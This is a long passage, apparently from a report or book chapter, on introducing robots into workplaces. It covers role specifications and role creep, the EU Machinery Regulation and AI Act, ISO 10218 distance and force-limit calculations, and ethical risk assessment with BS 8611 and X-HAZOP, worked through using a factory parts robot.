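One software update could make the change overnight. On Monday morning the worker would see the same machine and wave it away as she did on Friday, not knowing that it would record her as refusing an inspection. The factory therefore has to tell people before the role changes, and preferably make the robot look different too.

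### Ways a role can go wrong

If nobody writes down the robot's role, people will make one up. *A Robot Among People* (2026) describes theatre workshops in which teenagers acted out scenes with robots in imagined public places. They used the robots as icebreakers, matchmakers, referees and scapegoats, and treated the same quality, such as persistence, as a strength in one scene and a weakness in another. These workshops are weak evidence about assembly workers, but a team could plausibly blame its late work on the robot.

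Unclear roles are a familiar problem among human employees. *Workplace Ambiguity and Technology Support for Autistic and IDD Workers* (2026), a study of autistic workers and workers with intellectual and developmental disabilities, cites Rizzo and colleagues' term "role ambiguity" for a lack of clear information about responsibilities, authority or expected performance. Some workers in the study could not tell what to do next or whose answer to follow. A person in that position can ask other people for help, whereas a robot will do whatever its software does by default.

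A robot's role can also grow beyond its written description. A worker asks the parts robot to take finished assemblies back to the store, since it is going there anyway. A team leader then has it count them, and someone in the office sorts the counts by bench. Each request is reasonable, but after six months the robot is measuring how much each person produces, which nobody approved. Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, argues that AI agents should leave authority over social arrangements with their users, even when other agents or devices try to redirect them. For a robot, this would mean referring any change of role back to its users. This is right but insufficient, because in the factory the users themselves made the requests. The specification has to name one person who may change the role, and that person should compare the robot's log with its list of tasks every month or so. Some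 additions will be worth keeping, probably including the return of finished assemblies.

Role conflict arises when people want different things from the same robot. In *Human-Robot Interaction Challenges in the Workplace*, Hoffman, Kshirsagar and Law cite a study of a shopping centre where customers expected a robot to give directions and information, while retailers and managers hoped it would create a warm and entertaining atmosphere. A robot that tells jokes to a customer who needs directions does what the retailers and managers hoped for but fails the customer.

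Giving one robot several roles makes conflict between them more likely. In *OfficeMate*, Pan, Tabatabaei and colleagues (2025) tested a robot that guides visitors, schedules meetings and leads breathing exercises. Most of the seven participants thought such a robot could support their well-being, but one wondered whether what it learned about them would reach their manager. The pilot was too small to show how common this worry is, but it is a sensible one, because people tell a well-being coach things they wouldn't tell their manager's secretary.

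This problem is most severe for general-purpose humanoids, because the same machine might carry bins in the morning, inspect assemblies after lunch and clean at night. People can partly work out what a simple machine is allowed to do from what it is able to do. A conveyor belt can't open a locker, but a humanoid can, whether or not its role permits it. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* argues more broadly that the more general an AI system's interface is, the less anyone should infer permission from technical ability.

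A humanoid therefore needs a separate specification for each role, a visible sign of which role it is in, and a rule against carrying data or permissions between roles. Some combinations are best avoided, such as helping a worker in the morning and inspecting her work in the afternoon. These limits give up some of the flexibility the factory wanted from a humanoid, but workers who can't tell whether the robot is helping or checking will probably act as if it is always checking.

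A robot's title or appearance can also lead people to overestimate what it can do. Onnasch and Roesler note that people expect a more human-like robot to understand natural speech, and may expect it to be more competent, knowledgeable and autonomous. During a handover, a worker who thinks of the robot as a colleague may assume that it can tell whether she has a firm grip on a heavy tray. If it instead releases the tray after a fixed time, the tray could land on her foot.

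The factory can improve the robot's sensing or lower people's expectations by giving it a plainer name, and the name is much cheaper. Nobody would expect a robot called a "parts carrier" to notice that a worker's grip is slipping. People may not like the robot much less with a plainer name, since Hoffman and colleagues cite research on home robots in which people preferred a butler or an assistant to a friend.

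## Meeting legal and physical safety requirements

A role specification binds only the factory that wrote it, and parts of it may conflict with outside rules, which are either laws or technical standards. The standards are mostly voluntary, but a company that ignores them usually creates difficulties for itself.

### What is binding and what is voluntary

The main law on building robots for the EU market is *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation. Nearly every robot meets its definition of machinery, though it has no separate category for robots. It applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive, which governs new machines until then.

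Dealers may keep selling machines that were lawfully on the market before that date, so a parts robot delivered in 2026 doesn't have to meet the new requirements unless someone substantially modifies it. A substantial modification is a physical or digital change that the manufacturer did not plan and that makes the machine dangerous enough to need new safeguards. Whoever makes the change takes on the manufacturer's duties. Doubling the arm's speed might count, but turning the parts robot into a quality inspector probably wouldn't, because it adds no physical danger.

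The health and safety requirements in Annex III of the Regulation are mandatory, but where current technology can't fully achieve an objective, the manufacturer only has to come as close as possible. The manufacturer must assess the risks of both the intended use and predictable misuse, such as shoving the arm aside. It must then remove hazards by design if it can, add protective measures against those that remain, and only after that rely on warnings, such as a sign telling workers to keep their heads back.

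The law leaves most technical detail to standards. If a manufacturer follows a harmonised standard, one whose reference the EU has published in its Official Journal, the authorities presume that the machine meets the requirements the standard covers. These standards are voluntary, but a manufacturer that chooses another method has to show that it works, which is usually more expensive. *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework* (Mahler, 2024) cites a count of 1,315 harmonised standards under the old directive. It also notes a 2024 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that such standards form part of EU law because of their legal effects.

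The Regulation covers the machine's design and its sale or first use. Eurofound (2024), the EU agency that studies working conditions, names a 1989 directive on safety and health at work as the main law for what happens afterwards. That directive puts duties on employers.

### What the Machinery Regulation requires of a robot's behaviour

Most of Annex III covers things like guards, wiring and stop buttons, but points 1.1.6, 1.2.1 and 1.3.7 also cover how a machine behaves towards people.

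Point 1.1.6, on ergonomics, requires the manufacturer to eliminate the operator's discomfort, fatigue and physical and psychological stress, or reduce them as far as possible. One principle it lists is avoiding a work rate determined by the machine. The parts robot would break this principle if it arrived every 90 seconds and took the old tray whether or not the worker had finished with it. A "wait" button would let her control the pace, if her employer allowed her to use it.

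The same point requires the manufacturer to adapt certain robots to respond to people "adequately and appropriately", for instance through words, gestures or body movement. These robots must also communicate their planned actions, and the reasons for them, in a way that operators can understand. The text doesn't specify whether they should do this through lights, speech or movement.

Under point 1.2.1, a robot's control system must not make it act beyond its "defined task and movement space", which roughly corresponds to the first two entries in the role specification. People must be able to correct the robot at all times. If software makes safety decisions, the robot must be able to record data about them, and the data must be kept for a year.

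The last requirement affects the specification for the parts robot, which deletes its logs after 30 days and most camera images immediately. If the requirement applies to this robot, the factory needs a separate safety record that it keeps for longer. The Regulation provides for that record only so that a manufacturer can show an authority that the machine complies. A manager who wants to know which workers keep the robot waiting would need another legal basis for consulting the record. Mahler adds that data protection law limits how long anyone may keep personal data, and that the Machinery Regulation doesn't address how to reconcile the two periods.

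Point 1.3.7, on moving parts, requires manufacturers to prevent dangerous contact and the psychological stress that interaction may cause. Their measures must suit two situations. In the first, people and machines share a space without working together. OSHwiki, the online encyclopaedia of the EU's workplace safety agency, gives the example of a worker passing a mail robot in a hallway. In the second, they interact, as the assembly worker and the parts robot do during a handover.

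The duties to respond appropriately and to stay within the defined task apply only to machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can operate with varying levels of autonomy. The European Union did not define that phrase in the Regulation, though Mahler reasonably infers that it covers machine learning. A humanoid that keeps learning on the job would clearly be included, but a parts robot that follows fixed rules about when to wait might not be. A robot that learned in the manufacturer's laboratory and no longer changes is harder to classify. These distinctions are odd because the worker at the bench has the same interest in an appropriate response however the programmers produced it. The requirements on stress apply to all these machines.

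"Operator" is also narrower in Annex III than in ordinary safety usage. It covers people who install, operate, adjust, maintain, clean, repair or move the machine. The technician is certainly an operator, while the electrician who has come to fix a light is not. The assembly worker may become one by pressing the "wait" button, but probably isn't one if she only takes trays. Point 1.3.7 doesn't limit its protection against stress to operators, so it arguably covers the electrician, but *Navigating the Machinery Regulation* finds it unclear whether manufacturers must assess psychological effects on third parties. I would include bystanders in the assessment anyway, because it takes little extra work and the electrician is the person most likely to be startled.

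### Mahler's criticisms

Mahler, a law professor in Oslo, reads the Regulation as mainly governing how companies manage risk. It sets aims and requires an assessment, but does not prescribe a solution. For example, a robot that drives itself must either keep to a specified zone or be able to detect obstacles, depending on what the assessment shows. A hospital could confine a transport robot to the pharmacy and laboratory wings, where staff have been trained, while a robot in the waiting room would need to detect people. Mahler also reads the requirement on stress broadly. A tall robot might intimidate a child or a patient without moving, and he thinks the manufacturer has to consider that.

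His most important criticism concerns the "defined task and movement space". The manufacturer must build in this limit, but the user often decides what the robot does and where, and changes both over time. A software update or a new gripper can extend the range of tasks again. The Regulation doesn't specify how broad the definition may be. A definition such as "moving objects indoors" rules out almost nothing, while "moving trays from this store to these eight benches" would prevent the factory from adding a ninth bench without going back to the manufacturer. It would be sensible for the manufacturer to set outer limits and the factory to set a narrower role within them, but the Regulation doesn't require the factory to do so.

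Mahler also questions the division of the public into "people", to whom the robot responds, and "operators", to whom it explains its plans. A hospital robot may need to treat a patient differently from a visiting relative, and the word "operator" seems wrong for someone near a machine that largely operates itself. The Regulation requires a supervisory function that lets a person stop or start a self-driving machine from a distance, or move it to a safe state. It doesn't specify when someone must be watching, so a factory could buy a fully compliant robot and leave the supervisor's screen unattended.

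Despite this, Mahler does not call for one comprehensive law on robots. Lawmakers can't easily predict a technology's effects before it spreads or control it afterwards, so he prefers to add rules step by step. He thinks the details of communication between robots and people are too technical for legislation and belong in standards. This is persuasive for the volume of a warning tone, but less so for how long a worker may keep the robot waiting, because the right limit depends on the workplace and an international committee can't know it.

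### The Machinery Regulation and the AI Act

Mahler's account of how the Regulation interacts with the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, is out of date. When he wrote it in 2024, both laws were going to apply to some robots. One example is a robot arm with a camera system that uses machine learning to stop the arm when it detects a hand, and that keeps learning in use. The Machinery Regulation required an outside body to assess such a system, which made it "high-risk" under the AI Act. The manufacturer would have had to meet two overlapping sets of requirements, including different periods for keeping different kinds of records.

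Under the Digital Omnibus on AI, an EU amending law in force since 27 July 2026, the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems no longer apply directly to AI that is part of a machine's safety system. The European Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Until the Machinery Regulation has its own harmonised standards on AI, manufacturers may use those written for the AI Act to show that they comply. As a result, manufacturers should in principle need only one conformity assessment for the whole machine, including its AI, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) by EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe.

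Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* argues that machinery will lack AI-specific rules for two years, and that standards can't create protections that the law doesn't guarantee. In its hypothetical example, a forklift's AI brake fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind some boxes. The driver brakes in time, but no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system failed.

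This criticism is only partly right. From January 2027, point 1.2.1 will require records of safety decisions for at least some of these systems. Moving machinery out of the AI Act's direct reach also didn't cause the delay. Machinery would have had to wait until 2 August 2028 anyway, because the amending law postponed the high-risk rules for AI in other regulated products until then. The critics' concern about future rules is better supported. Annex III has no counterpart yet to the AI Act's rules on the quality of training data, and EUROGIP agrees that the outcome depends on what the Commission writes.

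The AI Act still applies directly to other software that a robot runs. Mahler's example is software that recognises emotions at work, which the Act prohibits except for medical or safety reasons. An engineer could not lawfully have the parts robot read the worker's face just to work out whether it was annoying her.

### The United States and China

The United States has no counterpart to Annex III. Its Occupational Safety and Health Administration has no standard specifically for robots and relies on general rules, such as those on guarding machines, and on each employer's duty to keep the workplace free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. An arm that makes someone lose sight of her screw falls far short of that threshold. The American version of the main international robot standard, ANSI/A3 R15.06, is voluntary, although a customer can make it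 binding by writing it into a contract. An American manufacturer therefore has to consider psychological stress if it sells to Europe, but no equivalent federal rule applies to its sales in the United States.

China may go further than either on ethics. On 2 December 2026 its industry ministry proposed a mandatory national ethics standard for humanoids, whereas Britain's BS 8611 is voluntary guidance. According to Global Times' *China’s MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* (2026), every humanoid would need a unique, tamper-proof identifier, and the standard would define the responsibilities of developers, manufacturers and operators. The ministry is still seeking comments, so the standard is not yet binding.

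### Why the standard judges the application

ISO 10218 is the main international safety standard for industrial robots. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published a new edition in February 2025 after nearly eight years of work, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025). Part 1 covers the robot as it leaves the manufacturer, and Part 2 covers the finished installation, including the gripper, the parts it holds and the bench where the robot works.

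The new edition incorporates ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 document on collaborative robots, so the main standard now includes its rules for sharing a workspace. ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025* lists other changes, including two classes of robot with different safety-function requirements, a test of the maximum force a Class I robot can exert, and requirements for cybersecurity where it affects safety.

The standard requires the application to be assessed because the same arm can be harmless in one job and dangerous in another. The risk depends on the surroundings as well as the tool. If somebody puts a cabinet behind the worker's stool, a push that would have moved her back a few centimetres could now crush her, and the arm's data sheet would not show this. Someone has to assess each arrangement and reassess it when the furniture moves, which is a burden for small factories.

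Manufacturing Dive, a trade news site, lists four ways to protect people in a collaborative application:

- With a monitored stop, the robot stands still while a person is in the shared area.
- With hand guiding, it moves only as a person steers it.
- With speed and separation monitoring, it slows down or stops in time to avoid reaching anyone.
- With power and force limiting, it may touch people, but not hard enough to injure them.

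The parts robot needs separation monitoring while it moves its arm near the bench and force limiting during the handover.

The robot also needs more than one standard. Part 2 (ISO, 2025) doesn't cover places open to the public or the hazards that arise when a robot moves around on a mobile platform. The wheeled base may count as a driverless industrial truck, which has its own standard. If it doesn't, the closest match is a standard for industrial mobile robots that ISO is still drafting. Service robots also have a standard, and ISO (2024) has circulated a revision.

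| Machine or part | Standard | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The robot's arm | ISO 10218-1 | Published in 2025 |
| The arm with its gripper, load and bench | ISO 10218-2 | Published in 2025 |
| The base, if it is a driverless industrial truck | ISO 3691-4 | Published |
| The base, if it is another kind of industrial mobile robot | ISO 26058-1 | Working draft in June 2026 |
| A service robot, for instance in a hotel | ISO 13482 | 2014 edition; revision unpublished in April 2026 |
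| An industrial robot that has to balance | ISO 25785-1 | Committee draft in June 2026 |

### How much distance the robot needs

Separation monitoring requires a minimum distance between person and robot. If the person comes closer, the robot must start to stop. ISO/TS 15066 gave this formula for it:

S = Sh + Sr + Ss + C + Zd + Zr

The calculation assumes that the person keeps walking towards the robot at the usual speed of 1.6 metres per second until the robot has stopped. The parts robot takes 0.1 seconds to react and 0.3 seconds to stop, its arm moves at 0.5 metres per second, and it brakes evenly. The right-hand column shows what happens if both the arm's speed and its stopping time double.

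| Term | Meaning | Parts robot | Both doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sh | How far the person walks while the robot reacts and stops | 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 m | 1.6 × 0.7 = 1.12 m |
| Sr | How far the arm moves before it starts to brake | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 m | 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.10 m |
| Ss | How far the arm moves while braking | 0.5 × 0.3 ÷ 2 = 0.075 m | 1.0 × 0.6 ÷ 2 = 0.30 m |
| C + Zd + Zr | Allowances for a body part reaching into the monitored area before the sensor detects it (C), and for errors in locating the person (Zd) and the robot (Zr) | 0.30 m | 0.30 m |
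| S | Minimum distance | about 1.07 m | 1.82 m |

More than half of the 1.07 metres comes from the person's walking, so the arm's stopping time matters more than its speed. Doubling only the speed would raise the distance to 1.19 metres, while doubling only the stopping time would raise it to 1.62 metres. Speed and stopping time usually rise together, because an arm moving twice as fast takes twice as long to stop with the same braking force. A factory comparing robots should ask for the stopping time with a full tray as well as the top speed.

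These figures apply to a robot with a parked base. If the base is rolling towards the person, the calculation also has to include its speed and braking distance. The walking speed may also be too low for somebody already at the bench, because a startled person's hand can move at 2 metres per second. At that speed, the distance would be about 1.23 metres, so a robot that startles people needs more room to be safe.

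The handover is a bigger difficulty, because the worker can't comfortably take a tray from more than a metre away. The arm has to come closer than the formula allows, so it must either stand still or be unable to hurt her if it touches her.

### How hard it may touch someone

ISO/TS 15066 sets limits on force for different parts of the body. For the chest, the limit is 140 newtons, roughly the weight of 14 kilograms, when a robot arm traps a person against something. The limit doubles to 280 newtons for a brief knock that the person can move away from.

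Engineers can't easily program a force into a moving arm, so they convert the limit into a speed. The model treats the chest as a spring. In a collision, the energy of the moving masses goes into compressing the spring, so ½μv² = F²/2k, and the highest permissible speed is

v = F / √(μk)

Here F is the force limit and k is the stiffness of the body part. μ combines the mass of the body part, mH, and the effective mass of the robot, mR, with 1/μ = 1/mH + 1/mR. For the chest, the published values are a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre and a mass of 40 kilograms. The robot's effective mass is half the mass of its moving parts plus its load. If the arm's moving parts weigh 12 kilograms and the tray weighs 2, mR is 8 kilograms and μ is about 6.7 kilograms.

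The speed limit for a brief knock to the chest is then 280 / √(6.7 × 25,000), or about 0.69 metres per second. The parts robot would pass at 0.5 metres per second, with a peak force of about 204 newtons, but fail at 1 metre per second, when the force would reach about 408 newtons.

The formula uses the speed at which the arm and the person approach each other, so whether the robot stays within the limit depends partly on how she moves. If she leans forward at 0.3 metres per second as the arm comes towards her, the peak force rises to about 327 newtons, which is over the limit even though the robot's motion hasn't changed. This is another practical reason for the arm to move when and where she expects.

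Pressure has limits too, because the same force hurts more through a sharp corner. For the breastbone the limit is 120 newtons per square centimetre, or 240 in a brief knock. A metal tray corner that hit half a square centimetre of it with 204 newtons would exert 408, so the trays need rounded corners or padding. The skull and face have no higher allowance for brief contact, so the factory should keep the arm below head height, even for someone bending down. The spring model is crude, so the team should check its results by measuring the force and pressure at the points where the arm could hit or trap someone.

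### Robots that fall when they stop

Both calculations assume that a robot is no longer dangerous once it has stopped. This is true of the parts robot, which rests on its wheels with or without power, but not of a two-legged robot, whose motors have to keep correcting its balance to keep it from falling.

A falling robot can release far more energy than the contact limits allow. If the centre of mass of the 129-kilogram Digit 5 dropped by 0.8 metres, it would release about 1,000 joules. Under the spring model, a knock that just reaches the 280-newton limit for the chest transfers about 1.6 joules. A person under the robot wouldn't absorb all the energy from the fall, but even a hundredth of it would be more than the chest limit allows.

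The Machinery Regulation doesn't resolve this. An emergency stop must end the dangerous process as quickly as possible without creating new risks, and a power failure must not lead to a dangerous situation. The Regulation allows a stop to trigger protective movements, so a humanoid could crouch before its motors switch off. But crouching requires working motors, joints and control software, and a failure in one of them may be the reason for the stop. Neura Robotics, a German manufacturer, has a partial solution for its two-legged model 4NE1, which weighs about 80 kilograms. The company's founder told Mint that if, say, a knee joint stops responding, the robot tries to regain its balance, and if it can't, it collapses onto itself. This should reduce the area in which it can hit someone, though a worker holding the other end of a crate would still be within that area.

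No published standard covers the risks of industrial robots that must keep balancing to stay upright. In its proposal for a new one, ISO explained that the standard for driverless trucks excludes balancing robots, ISO 10218 leaves out the risks of moving around, and ISO 13482 doesn't cover industrial settings. The new standard, ISO 25785-1, will apply to industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability", however many legs, wheels or arms they have. It would cover a robot that balances on two wheels but not a humanoid on a stable four-wheeled base. Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the American trade association A3, told ZDNet Korea that the industry couldn't easily agree on what a humanoid is. What a robot does when the power fails is a better basis for a safety rule than whether it counts as a humanoid.

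ISO approved the project in May 2025, and more than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on it. By June 2026 the text was a committee draft, which the responsible committee reviews before a wider vote. Franklin expects publication around May 2028. Until then, a factory that wants to use balancing robots has to either rely on the manufacturer's own risk assessment to let them work among people, or fence them off.

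### What the rules leave undefined

The parts robot could meet every numerical requirement while reaching across the worker as she drives her screw. The arm comes closer than 1.07 metres, but force limiting allows this, and its speed of 0.5 metres per second is within the limit for her chest. The robot also stays inside its movement space if the manufacturer defined that space as the whole bench.

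The remaining terms have no numerical limits, most importantly "appropriately". The Machinery Regulation gives examples of how a robot may respond to people, such as through speech and gestures, but not of what an appropriate response would be. It is hard to see how it could, since the right response depends on the robot's role. The manufacturer has to meet the requirement before the sale, when it may not know what that role will be, let alone what people in the buyer's factory consider rude.

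The requirement to reduce stress to "the minimum possible" has a similar weakness. ISO/TS 15066 could set pressure limits because researchers had pressed an instrument against 100 healthy adults and recorded when it began to hurt. Annex III has no such figure for stress. Researchers have begun to account for stress in robot design. *PRO-MIND* (2024), for example, adjusts a robot's motion based on safety limits, human stress and productivity together. But someone still has to decide how much stress is acceptable for a given increase in trays per hour.

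A future harmonised standard might define some of these terms, and regulators or courts may eventually define them in a dispute. Until then, the manufacturer and the factory have to supply their own definitions and be able to defend them. For the parts robot, they could write in the risk assessment that when a worker's hands are busy, the appropriate response is to wait at the end of the bench, and explain why. An inspector could still disagree, but would have a specific definition to assess.

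## Assessing ethical hazards before use

A factory that must minimise stress but has no numerical target needs a way to identify how its robot could harm people and decide which problems to fix first. For physical dangers, safety engineers list what could injure someone, judge how likely and how serious each injury is, and reduce the worst risks. An ethical risk assessment extends this procedure to harms such as stress, lost privacy and lost skill.

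The main guide to assessing ethical hazards is BS 8611, which the British standards body BSI published in 2016 and revised in 2023. In *Ethical Risk Assessment for Social Robots*, Winfield, van Maris and colleagues call it almost certainly the world's first explicitly ethical standard in robotics.

### What BS 8611 contains

Three definitions underlie the guide:

- Ethical harm is anything likely to compromise psychological, societal or environmental well-being.
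- An ethical hazard is a potential source of ethical harm.
- Ethical risk is the probability of ethical harm, given how often and how severely people are exposed to a hazard.

The parts robot's log of how long it waits at each bench is a hazard. The harm is the anxiety of a worker who thinks her manager reads the log. The risk depends on how often she has reason to worry and how much the worry troubles her. Physical dangers matter too, because a robot arm that could hit a worker can frighten her without touching her.

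The core of the 2016 edition is a table of 20 hazards in four groups: societal, application, commercial and financial, and environmental. The hazards include deception, addiction and loss of employment. For each one, the table gives the risk, a measure to reduce it, a comment and a way to check the measure. A trade article, *BS 8611:2016, ethical design and application of robots* (2017), reproduces a row about robots that trust the wrong person. The risk is malign or inadequate human control, and the measure is a model of who may properly control the robot. The factory's role specification already includes a simple version of this model, a list of who may give the parts robot which instructions.

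According to BSI (2023), the revision of BS 8611 updated the table of hazards and the clauses on ethical guidelines and on checking, and otherwise made editorial corrections. BSI's proposal for the revision, *BS 8611 Robots and robotic devices*, explains that it was needed because new types of robot had appeared since 2016, with new ethical hazards. The proposal also warns that the measures in the guide may not be enough in every situation. A team that knows the old edition can probably keep its procedure, but should work from the new table.

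Nobody can claim to comply with BS 8611. The foreword to the 2016 edition rules this out because the document only offers guidance and recommendations, and the 2023 edition is still a guide. A compliance label would mean little to customers anyway, since two teams could follow the guide carefully and reach different conclusions. But without compliance to check, no inspector will notice if a company fills in the table hastily and then ignores it, though a customer or a union can still ask to see it.

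### Finding the hazards

A team can begin by going through the guide's list and asking which hazards apply. Winfield and colleagues consider the list an excellent starting point but incomplete, and a team that relies on it alone will tend to miss hazards peculiar to its own workplace.

McGinn, Scott and colleagues (2023), in *Ethical assessment of a hospital disinfection robot*, combined BS 8611 with the ethics canvas while preparing to introduce the robot in the radiology department of a European hospital. The canvas is a worksheet modelled on one that companies use to sketch business plans, and McGinn (2020) had already tried it out for robots in *Informing the Design of HRI Systems through Use of the Ethics Canvas*. The team first used the canvas to identify 49 ways in which the robot was likely to affect the people concerned and 11 ways in which its failure or misuse could affect the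 hospital's service, and derived eight measures from them. It then applied BS 8611, found nine risks that it considered highly likely, and proposed eight more measures.

McGinn and colleagues conclude that the tools complement each other, because the canvas encourages critical thinking from the bottom up while BS 8611 gives a broader view from the top down. Half of the measures came from the second tool, which is a good reason not to stop after the first. However, a team that examines the same robot twice would probably find something new the second time with any method, and the study doesn't show whether the additional measures were due to the tool itself or to the second look.

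A 2025 method called X-HAZOP gives a team a more systematic way to look for unlisted hazards. It adapts HAZOP, a "hazard and operability" analysis developed for chemical plants. In HAZOP, engineers apply a set of guide words to each part of a process, asking for example what would happen if there were more flow through a pipe, less flow or none. *X-HAZOP*, by Menon, Rainer and colleagues, uses eight guide words: more, less, early, late, opposite, different, in addition and never. Participants apply them to what the robot does, how it looks and how much it decides alone. The main change is that participants compare the robot with what its user expects, whereas chemical engineers compare the plant with its design.

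Applied to the parts robot, five of the guide words lead to five hazards:

- *Early*: the next tray arrives before the worker has finished with the last one, and she feels hurried.
- *In addition*: the robot logs its waiting times as well as delivering parts, and she feels watched.
- *Never*: the robot breaks down and no tray comes, but after a year of deliveries she no longer knows her way around the store.
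- *Different*: the arm unfolds from a side she didn't expect, and it frightens her.
- *Less*: the robot senses less about her grip than she believes, so she trusts it to hold a tray that it is about to release.

The pressure on the worker to go faster comes partly from the role specification. The factory set the two-minute waiting limit to protect busy workers, but if the robot stands at the end of the bench and then calls the dispatcher, the worker may feel that she is being timed.

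X-HAZOP also has a preliminary stage for people without technical training, who can't discuss a robot they don't understand. Participants write a short story or description of the robot, then use another set of guide words to find where there is too much information, or where an explanation comes too late or is missing.

Menon and colleagues tried the hazard-finding stage in two workshops. Five university researchers discussed ARI, a humanoid robot with a touchscreen, and 13 pupils aged 13 to 17 discussed a smaller humanoid called Pepper. Both groups considered a robot that reminds people to take their medicine, offers a video call to someone who seems lonely and suggests exercises to someone who hasn't moved for a while. The workshops produced three hazards that are not in BS 8611:

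- Erosion of confidence: a user begins to doubt her own feelings because the robot keeps suggesting that she is lonely.
- Cultural flattening: she loses touch with her own culture because the robot promotes the habits of another.
- Lack of associative control: she comes to think of company as a remedy for something wrong with her.

Of the pupils who answered the question, 75% thought they would have missed at least one hazard without the method. This is encouraging but weak evidence. The hazards they had in mind were dehumanisation, lack of privacy and cultural flattening. BS 8611 already lists the first two, so reading the list might have helped them just as much, but no comparison group did this. The five adults also wrote *EHAZOP* (Menon, Rainer and colleagues, 2024), the paper that first described the workshop. The storytelling stage was tested separately, with writers working on their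 own fiction rather than on descriptions of a robot, and nobody has yet tested the two stages together.

Menon and colleagues leave factory robots to future work. They expect difficulties because the people affected may understand little about specialised industrial machines. The parts robot should be one of the easier cases, since the workers see it all day and its job is simple.

### Rating the hazards

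BS 8611 allows a team to analyse risks in words, in numbers or both. A simple option is to score likelihood and severity from 1 to 3 and multiply them. A description of each score helps people to mean the same thing by it:

| Score | Likelihood | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Probably affects nobody in the first year | Irritation that passes by the end of the shift |
| 2 | Probably affects a few people in the first year | Lasting stress or noticeably worse work |
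| 3 | Probably affects most people who work near the robot | Injury, illness or someone leaving the job |

A result of 6 or 9 is high, 3 or 4 is medium, and 1 or 2 is low. Multiplying likelihood by severity gives an unlikely broken foot (1 × 3) the same score as an irritation that affects nearly everyone (3 × 1). The team should therefore require a measure against every hazard with a severity of 3, however unlikely it is.

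The 2016 edition adds a useful benchmark, which is that a robot's ethical risk should not be higher than that of a human who performs the same action. A person who brought the parts would also see how fast everyone works, but wouldn't record it to the second, so the robot poses a greater privacy risk and needs a measure to reduce it. The benchmark is less useful where people already behave badly, because a robot could meet it by behaving no worse than, for example, a human who shouted at slow workers when bringing the parts.

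### Choosing a measure

Measures to reduce risk follow the same order of preference as under the Machinery Regulation, with design changes first. The remaining risk should be as low as reasonably practicable.

Winfield and colleagues illustrate this with RoboTed, an imaginary teddy bear with cameras for eyes, an internet connection and a chatbot. It recognises its owner, tells stories and lets parents watch and listen remotely. They rated 13 hazards, four of them as high. Some of their measures add functions, such as a need to sleep that limits how long a child can play, while others restrict them, such as preventing the chatbot from saying "I like you". Because parents might rely on the bear to mind their child, they recommended removing the child-minding function.

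This is the most valuable kind of result, though it is easier to achieve with a toy that nobody has to sell. Winfield and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear whether a company that adopted all these measures could still make an adequate return.

They also assessed a real toy, Purrble, which children calm by cuddling. They found no privacy risks, because Purrble stores no data and has no network connection, but they did find harms from what the toy might signify. For example, other children could take it as a sign that its owner has mental health problems. The factory could have a similar problem if it always sent the robot first to benches that had fallen behind, because colleagues would soon treat a visit as a sign that someone was slow.

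For the parts robot, the best measure against pace pressure is a small rack at the end of each bench. The robot leaves the tray there and drives on, so nobody keeps it waiting. This also removes most of the waiting times from the log. The full assessment could look like this:

| Hazard | Likelihood × severity | Design change | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace pressure | 3 × 2 = 6, high | The robot leaves trays on a rack and does not wait | Workers rate time pressure anonymously before the robot arrives and three months later. The average should not rise. |
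| Sense of being watched | 3 × 2 = 6, high | The log drops bench numbers after one day, and until then only the technician can read them | An outsider tries to work out from a month of logs which bench is slowest, and should do no better than by guessing. Workers say what they think the robot records. |
| Loss of skill | 2 × 2 = 4, medium | Each worker collects her own parts for one shift a month | The team puts a wrong part in some trays and compares how many workers notice with the number in the first week. |
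| Fear | 2 × 2 = 4, medium | The arm stays folded while the robot drives, and a light comes on a second before it moves | An observer counts flinches in the first week and after a month, including those of visitors. |
| Misplaced trust | 1 × 3 = 3, medium | The gripper holds on until its sensors show that the worker is carrying the weight, and heavy trays go on the rack | Testers take a tray with a loose grip many times. The robot should never let go early. |

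The factory has to keep any year-long safety record the law requires separate from this log, or the record would undo the measure against watching workers. The factory could lock the record and open it only for an investigation, with a workers' representative present.

### Checking the measures and informing people

The 2016 edition suggests six ways to check a measure: user validation, software verification, expert guidance, economic and social assessment, legal assessment and compliance tests. The parts robot needs at least two of these checks for the same hazard. A programmer can verify that the software deletes bench numbers from the log after a day, but only the workers can say whether they still feel watched. If they do, the measure has failed even though the software works, because the guide treats perceived harm as a source of fear and stress in itself.

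A check also needs enough trials to rule out failures that are rare but still matter. Suppose testers take a tray with a loose grip 100 times and the robot never drops it. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 100. If workers take trays loosely ten times a day, that could mean a dropped tray roughly every three days. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 trials without a failure, which would be better done with a test rig than with people.

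Some checks need repeating because robots that start out identical may learn different things and come to pose different risks. The 2016 edition therefore recommends that designers and operators be able to identify such changes in each robot. A robot also needs a new assessment when it takes on a new role. If the parts robot became a quality inspector, its job would be to watch people's work, and the existing measure to protect people from being watched would no longer be enough.

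The last step is to inform people about the risks that remain. BS 8611 recognises that some people will be unable to read a manual, notice a warning sign or hear an alarm. In a noisy factory, almost everyone will sometimes miss a warning. A picture at the entrance could show a visiting electrician where the robot's arm reaches, and a card on each bench could list what the robot records and whom to call about it. But information only works if people take it in, so it is a poor substitute for making the robot itself safer, for example by fitting a better gripper.

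### IEEE 7000 and China's humanoid standards

IEEE 7000, which the engineers' association IEEE published in 2021, starts from what people value instead of what could go wrong. A team describes how the system will work and whom it will affect, asks those people what matters to them, and ranks the answers. The team then turns these values into requirements and designs the system to meet them, assessing risks and keeping people informed as it goes.

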